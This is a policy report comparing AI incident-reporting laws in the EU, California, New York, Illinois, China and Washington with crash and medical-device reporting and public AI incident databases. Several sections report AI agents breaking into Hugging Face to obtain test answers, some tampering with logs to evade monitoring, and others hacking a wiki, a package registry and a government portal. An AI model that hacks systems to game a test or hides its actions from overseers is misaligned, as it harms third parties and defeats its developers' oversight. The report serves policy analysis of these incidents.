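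### High-risk systems, and a postponed duty

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many ordinary products used for sensitive tasks such as hiring, lending and deciding who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued in September 2025, describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that would help authorities spot harmful patterns.

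According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if somebody died. The limit is two days for the most severe or widespread cases. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident without altering evidence that the authorities may need.

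The Commission originally expected these rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that one of these, which requires certain organisations using such systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, will start on 2 December 2027. Article 73 relies on the same classification of systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

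### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

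The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

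A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

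Only the provision on deception covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and it covers very few of them. Theft of a model's weights that causes only financial loss is not reportable, though it counts under the law's whistleblower protections.

The report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Unlike the EU's Code, it doesn't ask for a root-cause analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting the law into practice, concludes that the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

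Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They could alert officials to a danger before anything happens, but they describe the company's own view of the risk and need not list incidents.

### New York and Illinois

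New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law on several key definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's three days start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California counts from the day the company discovers the incident. Suppose engineers find out on 1 March that a model has deceived them and escaped their controls, and the company's lawyers decide on 20 March that the event meets the legal definition. New York's deadline would then be 23 March. If California counted from 1 March, its deadline would be 16 March, a week earlier, even though California allows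 15 days and New York allows three.

A company could argue that it had not discovered a *critical safety incident* until its lawyers reached their conclusion. SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the text alone doesn't settle whether this is right. New York's new office can make rules and may be able to clarify that state's law.

Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta say that Illinois and New York define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as California. The shorter deadlines will therefore speed up reports of the same rare events but won't add many new reports.

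### China's duties on content

China's reporting rules are mostly about what AI systems produce. Under Article 14 of its 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider that finds unlawful content must promptly remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules on "deep synthesis" (generating or altering media, as in deepfakes) require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report in a "timely" way.

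The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 14 is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. But the Chinese rules cover services far less capable than frontier models, and companies must report illegal content even if it hasn't injured anyone. A Chinese provider could have to report a single illegal image, while a Californian developer whose agents broke into another company might have nothing to report. Reports made under one rule may not provide useful information about the problem the other addresses.

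### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer reports that a few days later the force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

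Companies therefore faced the demand before there was a settled way to meet it. "Immediately" doesn't specify when the time to report begins, and "incidents" could mean anything from a jailbreak to a major cyberattack. The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in the same month define a control incident more carefully and provide channels for reporting one, but they are voluntary. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still setting up the reporting process.

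California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. If it does so and fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law, even if the federal document is only guidance.

Congress could also replace the state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary, describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on incident reporting. So companies preparing for January can't be sure how long the state deadlines will last.

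### Who sees the reports, and the penalties for not filing

Reports under the EU's Code go to the AI Office and national authorities rather than the public. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law, on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, with details anonymised and combined. It can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies.

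SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and somebody died, the law's reporting provisions would require the developer to tell the state but not the hospital.

Members of the public can file reports too, through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal, and New York's law provides for a similar channel. California must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public.

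The maximum fines differ widely:

| Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum EU fine for breaching the reporting rules in Article 73 at 3% of turnover, and the Act sets the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In California, the same company would risk a $1 million penalty for failing to report an incident, which may be less than it would lose from a week of bad publicity.

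A smaller frontier developer in California has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under SB 53 for failing to report. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under that law. New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so a person harmed by an unreported incident can't sue under it.

Companies may hesitate to report because they fear that regulators or courts will treat the report as a confession. To reassure them, the European Commission states in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

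### The Hugging Face breach in California

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a hacking test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

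Most of the definition supports that conclusion. Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The provision on deception is less clear. Some of the agents tried to tamper with logs, which could count as deceiving OpenAI to defeat its monitoring. The exception for tests might not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking.

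But the deception would also have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. It arguably did, since SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause one. The counterargument is that stealing test answers is far less harmful than killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property. Snow's reading is reasonable, but the law allows others.

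A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That limit is sensible, because reports of stolen passwords could overwhelm a state office. Leaving out an attack that an AI company's own models carried out without instructions is harder to defend. Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI itself, which had previously opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it.

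State Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack even though there was no duty to report it. He could do so because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already made it public.

### The Hugging Face breach in the EU

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the breach. Whether it had to is disputed, for two separate reasons.

Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which sets the five-day limit for such breaches.

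The other reason is that the Act may not cover the model involved. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If the exclusion applies to that model, OpenAI may have no duty to report the model's behavior, however dangerous it is.

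However, some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. Because a released model took part, the case for a duty to report is considerably stronger. OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack if it had happened a week earlier, or if only the research model had taken part. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

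OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this the next day. If every rule had applied, New York's deadline would have been 23 July at the earliest, the Code's 25 July and California's 4 August. None of these rules clearly requires companies to report earlier warning signs, such as the notes that staff saw agents leaving each other in May.

### What OpenAI did not report

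OpenAI did not notify the AI Office about the German wiki that its agents took over. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September 2026 that OpenAI also did not file a report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw.

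Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The text of the Act partly supports that reading for the wiki incident, in which nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. But if the researchers are right about RubyGems, that incident looks more like the Hugging Face incident than the wiki one, and it is harder to explain why OpenAI reported only one of the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents.

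Disclosure of other break-ins has also been left to the company. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A 72-hour limit would have made both disclosures much faster if it had covered them. According to Fischer and Presta, no such breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition by the end of November.

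The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Huxiu reports that the office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers by the end of August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke only of requests for information, which are an earlier and milder step.

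GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, even when the company has reported everything it should, and does not require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### The benefits chatbot

The frontier laws would barely cover the benefits chatbot, which wrongly turns away part-time workers because of an old income limit. In California, only the laboratory that trained the underlying model could have a duty to report, because the firm that built the chatbot and the office that uses it are not frontier developers. The laboratory would have nothing to report, because the chatbot's mistake caused no bodily injury from stolen weights or a loss of control.

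A larger error would not change this. Losses would pass $1 billion only if more than 333,000 families lost $3,000 each. Even then, the chatbot would not have helped to build a weapon, committed an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or evaded anyone's control. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their laws would not cover the mistake either.

A death might not count as a reportable incident if, for example, a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide after its developer unintentionally trained it to agree with whatever people say. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, and it is debatable whether the developer has lost control of it. In the EU, by contrast, a death that the system directly or indirectly led to is a serious incident, and a model provider that has signed the Code would have ten days to report it. The EU rule therefore covers more everyday harm, although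 a company may dispute that its chatbot caused the death.

Article 73 comes closest to covering the benefits chatbot's mistake. If the city were in the EU and the postponed rules were in force, the chatbot might count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. The firm could object that the chatbot only gives information and that a caseworker decides each claim.

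The firm would also have to accept that the incident was serious. Missed payments could harm a family's health if it could no longer afford food or medicine. If most of the part-time workers were women, the error might also breach EU rules on equal treatment in social security. But neither conclusion is obvious, and a firm that wanted to avoid reporting the incident could decide that it was only an error about an income limit.

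If the firm does decide to report, the 15 days run out on 26 June, because the office opens the legal-aid adviser's letter on 10 June and tells the firm the next day. The deadline is five days before the office warned claimants in the original example, and 86 days after the first missed payment. The duty to report might speed up the last stage of the response, but it would not shorten the weeks when the letter lay unopened.

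China's rules would probably not help, because an outdated income limit is inaccurate but not unlawful. The US task force's demand is aimed at incidents such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Makers of cars and medical devices, however, must report some ordinary malfunctions and injuries under older laws, whether or not AI was involved.

### How many reports have the authorities received?

None of these authorities appears to have published a count of incident reports. California's first annual summary is due in 2027, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

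A total of zero could mean that no critical safety incident had happened, that companies had failed to notice one, or that they had decided their incidents did not qualify. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If that remains true, California's first summary could be accurate but contain almost nothing, even after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations.

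In the EU, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki or RubyGems cases. The public knows this mainly because journalists asked. The Commission does not seem to have a full count of incidents either. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response.

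## What does compulsory reporting show for driverless cars and medical devices?

US regulators of cars and medical devices have required incident reports for much longer than regulators of general-purpose AI have. They publish many of the details online, so outsiders can see what compulsory reporting achieves. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expects about 9,600 reports a year on automated driving alone.

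### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021 because its older rules did not provide most of the information it needed. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, carmakers under those rules had to report only a limited set of deaths and injuries, once a quarter, and reported deaths only after somebody had alleged a defect. The reports did not identify cars with automated driving, and companies that only operated such cars generally did not have to report.

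The order applies to the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It distinguishes two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

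These are the deadlines in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
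| Lesser damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that rule, crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact would be missing from the data.

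The time to report starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the information. This is stricter than New York's AI law, under which a company must first determine that an incident occurred.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA dropped that deadline because it required companies to keep staff available at weekends, and NHTSA's own follow-up often took several days to begin. It also said that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash anyway.

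The reporting duty is fairly cheap to meet. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the labour costs the whole industry about $2.4 million a year.

### What the counts show

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, breaks down the reports it expects each year:

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crashes | 3,704 |
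| Automated-driving crashes, five-day reports | 2,810 |
| Automated-driving crashes, monthly reports | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |
| Total | 9,574 |

These are forecasts, but NHTSA says the figure for driver assistance is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. An unofficial tracker, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, had matched 2,686 reports to known fleets by September 2026. It matches only part of each vehicle's identification number, so the count may include reports about cars outside those fleets.

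Some of the reports contain information that the public would otherwise lack. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal, and nobody had publicly connected those four with Autopilot or with Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further cases. A report that a system was on does not show that it caused the crash, but it gives investigators and families a reason to ask whether it did.

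Reports can also help NHTSA spot a pattern in crashes that look minor individually. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, one of the companies named in the order, after identifying 16 crashes. Only one involved an injury, which was minor. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones. In August, 106 days after the investigation began, NHTSA received Avride's recall of the software in 223 vehicles.

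### Why a count is not a crash rate

Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. For example, if a company has three times as many crashes while driving four times as far, its crash rate per mile falls by a quarter.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. The agency's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, argues that this makes the counts less useful.

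Totals also depend on how much each company knows about crashes involving its cars. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while the maker of a less connected car may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA requires companies to pass on new information but not to search for it. A high total may therefore reflect better data, so Tesla's total is not directly comparable with that of a carmaker that gets little information from its cars.

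The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had to filter these reports heavily to calculate a crash rate. Its study, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then about a quarter of the remaining crashes, for example because the automation was off or the car was not on a public road. That left 736 crashes, and they judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of these to the police.

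Waymo was the only company that had published its driverless mileage. It had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about four per million miles. The gap ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

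This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, although it rests partly on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report. Nobody outside Cruise and Zoox knows how far their cars drove, so outsiders can't do a similar calculation for the 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise or the ten involving Zoox.

A crash count is also weak evidence of who was at fault. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reviews 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In about 60% of the crashes with automated driving engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. In rear-end collisions, the other vehicle almost always ran into the automated one.

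The 2025 amendment removed many of these cases by no longer requiring reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car. It also ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle needed towing. The new data are more useful for finding defects, but a fall in reports after June 2025 could be due entirely to the rule change.

Several people and organisations asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect more data, including mileage. NHTSA refused because it regards the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. Mileage with driver assistance switched on could be hard to collect for privately owned cars that send little data to their manufacturers. This is much less of a problem for robotaxi operators, which monitor their fleets closely, and Waymo already publishes its mileage.

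### Failures without a collision

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't cover many dangerous events. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may harm the patient without hitting anything. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

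Waymo's robotaxis also drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing a fix on 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was installed. Some of the increase could come from people watching Waymo's cars more closely, but if the fix had worked, there should have been few incidents for them to report.

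Waymo reported no collisions in these cases, so the order did not require crash reports. NHTSA can still investigate such events, and also uses public complaints and news stories. But it declined to make companies report near misses, saying this would increase their workload. A near miss with a school bus therefore enters the official record only if somebody else notices it or the company volunteers it.

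### What companies can keep confidential

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, without personal details. Companies can ask it to withhold three other items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

These are some of the most useful parts of the form for outsiders, who may be unable to tell whether a Tesla was using Autopilot or FSD without the version, and will find it hard to know what happened without the written account.

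Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every written account of its crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. It released all 17 accounts in May 2026. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although some were worrying.

The accounts also changed the meaning of some entries. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in at least two crashes, an employee was driving the car remotely. While the accounts were secret, these crashes made the automated system look worse because they could be mistaken for software failures. Anyone assessing Tesla's remote driving would not have known to count them.

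Tesla has continued to ask for confidentiality elsewhere. In a March letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold material from its answers to questions about eight reported incidents.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). Cruise says its car could not have avoided hitting her. The car stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She was seriously injured.

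The rules at the time required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA within one day and send an update within ten. It reported promptly, but its first written reports described the collision and left out the dragging.

Cruise also met regulators the next day and tried to show them a video of the whole event, but internet problems probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly or in full. Its staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. These findings come from an inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired.

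The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis* attributes the suspension to Cruise's failure to disclose details in its first meetings with regulators. The California Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permit too. Several penalties followed:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
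| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

NHTSA's penalty was about 1% of the $139 million maximum that its current order sets for a related series of violations. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more than the fines, since it could no longer run its driverless service in California. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

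Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. It criticised Cruise's leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude towards regulators (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. Their concern was understandable, because a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but it drew attention away from what the robotaxi did next.

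The law firm's inquiry did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, and SiliconANGLE reported this under the headline *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Ten months later, in its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The inquiry's finding is hard to reconcile with that admission, and readers who relied on the headline would have had too favourable a picture of Cruise.

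The inquiry also left out GM's internal discussions, although it quoted Cruise's at length, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. GM, too, was the law firm's client.

Even so, the 195-page report gave the public an unusually detailed account of how a company handled an incident. Cruise published it partly because a judge at the Public Utilities Commission had ordered the company to attach it to its settlement motion, as a filing by Cruise (2024) shows.

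The case also weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for dropping the one-day deadline, which was that companies tell it about serious crashes directly. Cruise did so but left out the most important fact. A written report at least creates a record that investigators can compare with the video. NHTSA declined in 2026 to require independent verification of reports, partly because checking would delay them. It could have checked a sample after they were filed without delaying any.

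### Who reports harm from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI to examine scans or monitor patients. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to it. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public.

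Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for doctors' offices and patients.

The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). An entry can identify the device, describe what happened to the patient and classify the fault. AI devices account for little of this very large database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023.

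Many of those reports were incomplete. Babic and colleagues checked four important fields and found that some were missing far more often than others. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or marked "No information", but as complete if it said "Not applicable", so their figures may understate how often reports lacked useful information.

A handful of devices accounted for most of the 943 reports, so an average across all the reports would mainly describe those products and reveal little about a typical AI tool for reading scans. The lack of reports about other devices could mean that they are safe, that few hospitals use them, or that nobody recognised their mistakes.

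*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. After release, 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates were lower than those for other devices that reached the market by the same route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is similar to an existing one.

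These low rates are encouraging only if people report harm from AI as reliably as harm from other devices. More devices were recalled than had any reported adverse event, which is odd. Manufacturers may have found some faults before anyone was hurt, which would be a good sign, but hospitals may have failed to connect some injuries with the software.

Hospitals often have little information to help them make that connection. The same study found that only 6.1% of the devices had reported safety risks, and that most of the FDA's published clearance summaries did not describe how the device had been tested.

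### Why the forms miss a model's errors

Staff can usually see when an infusion pump stops or a wire breaks, but an AI model can give a wrong answer while every part of the device works normally. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system is poorly suited to problems such as a model performing worse because its patients no longer resemble those in its training data.

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to check 10,000 scans a year, 200 of which show a tumour. The software detects 95% of tumours, as its manufacturer promised, so it misses 10 a year. The hospital then buys new scanners that produce slightly different images. The detection rate falls to 85%, so the software now misses 30 tumours a year.

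Each of the 30 misses looks like one of the ten expected ones. A doctor may discover a missed tumour only months later, and may reasonably decide that no malfunction occurred, since the manufacturer never promised perfect results. If the doctor does report it, the report covers one patient and one device, so it would not show that the error rate had tripled.

Adding the software version and the type of scanner to the form would help the manufacturer group related cases. But the manufacturer would also need to know how many scans the software had read and how many of those patients turned out to have tumours. NHTSA's crash reports similarly leave out the number of miles driven, and IIHS could supply that figure for Waymo only because the company had chosen to publish it.

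## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

US agencies publish reports of failures in cars and medical devices, but no regulator does the same for most AI products. People who want to know what harm chatbots, hiring software or deepfakes have done rely largely on four public collections, which draw mainly on the news. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues gathered entries from three of them, which gives an idea of their relative sizes.

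| Collection | How entries get in | Entries in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a report; editors decide | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Anyone can submit a report; editors decide | 1,478 |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software collects and labels news stories | 7,027 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Language models classify the AIID's entries | Not included |

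### From a news story to an entry

Suppose a newspaper reports that the benefits chatbot wrongly turned claimants away. Any reader can send the article to the AIID. An editor first checks whether the database already covers the event, because a second article or a later lawsuit belongs in the existing entry. If the event is new, the editor works through five questions that Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

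- Did a specific event take place?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did anyone suffer harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The benefits story would pass. The editor would write a neutral description of about 500 characters, using words such as "allegedly" where needed, and tag the developer, deployer, people harmed and system. Hundreds of wrong answers caused by the same outdated income limit would probably share one entry. A story that the chatbot had been offline for a day would normally not get an entry.

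The AIAAIC repository also accepts public submissions, but it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, it focuses on transparency, accountability and effects on society. A simple rule-based program that nobody would call AI might therefore qualify if it cut off people's benefits.

The OECD's monitor collects news in many languages almost as it appears. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor logged 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. The AIID's human editors produce better records but work more slowly, and they rely heavily on English-language media and prominent cases.

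MIT's tracker takes its incident reports from the AIID and uses a language model to classify them, because human classification would take too long as the database grows. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm in each incident and assigns the incident a cause, a subject area and a risk level under the EU AI Act. The accuracy of the tracker's charts therefore depends on how well the model classifies the reports.

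### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of that judgement. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers. The researchers compared these answers with those of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

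The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk level, so they agreed with the reviewers' final answers less than chance would predict.

The researchers then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' explanations and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications.

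That result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers improved the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the final test. They plan to hold back other incidents for a later check. The sample is also tiny, so a model that gets seven of the ten incidents right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

The comparison also favours the models. Suppose each reviewer is right about 80% of incidents and they make unrelated mistakes. They will then agree with each other at most 68% of the time:

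0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If the two humans' final answers are always correct, a model that is right 70% of the time will beat this "human baseline" despite being less accurate than either human. Ten incidents were enough to reveal a major failure, such as the trouble with EU risk levels, but too few to rank the better models or to show that the tracker's severity ratings are reliable.

### Why 362 incidents is not a rate of harm

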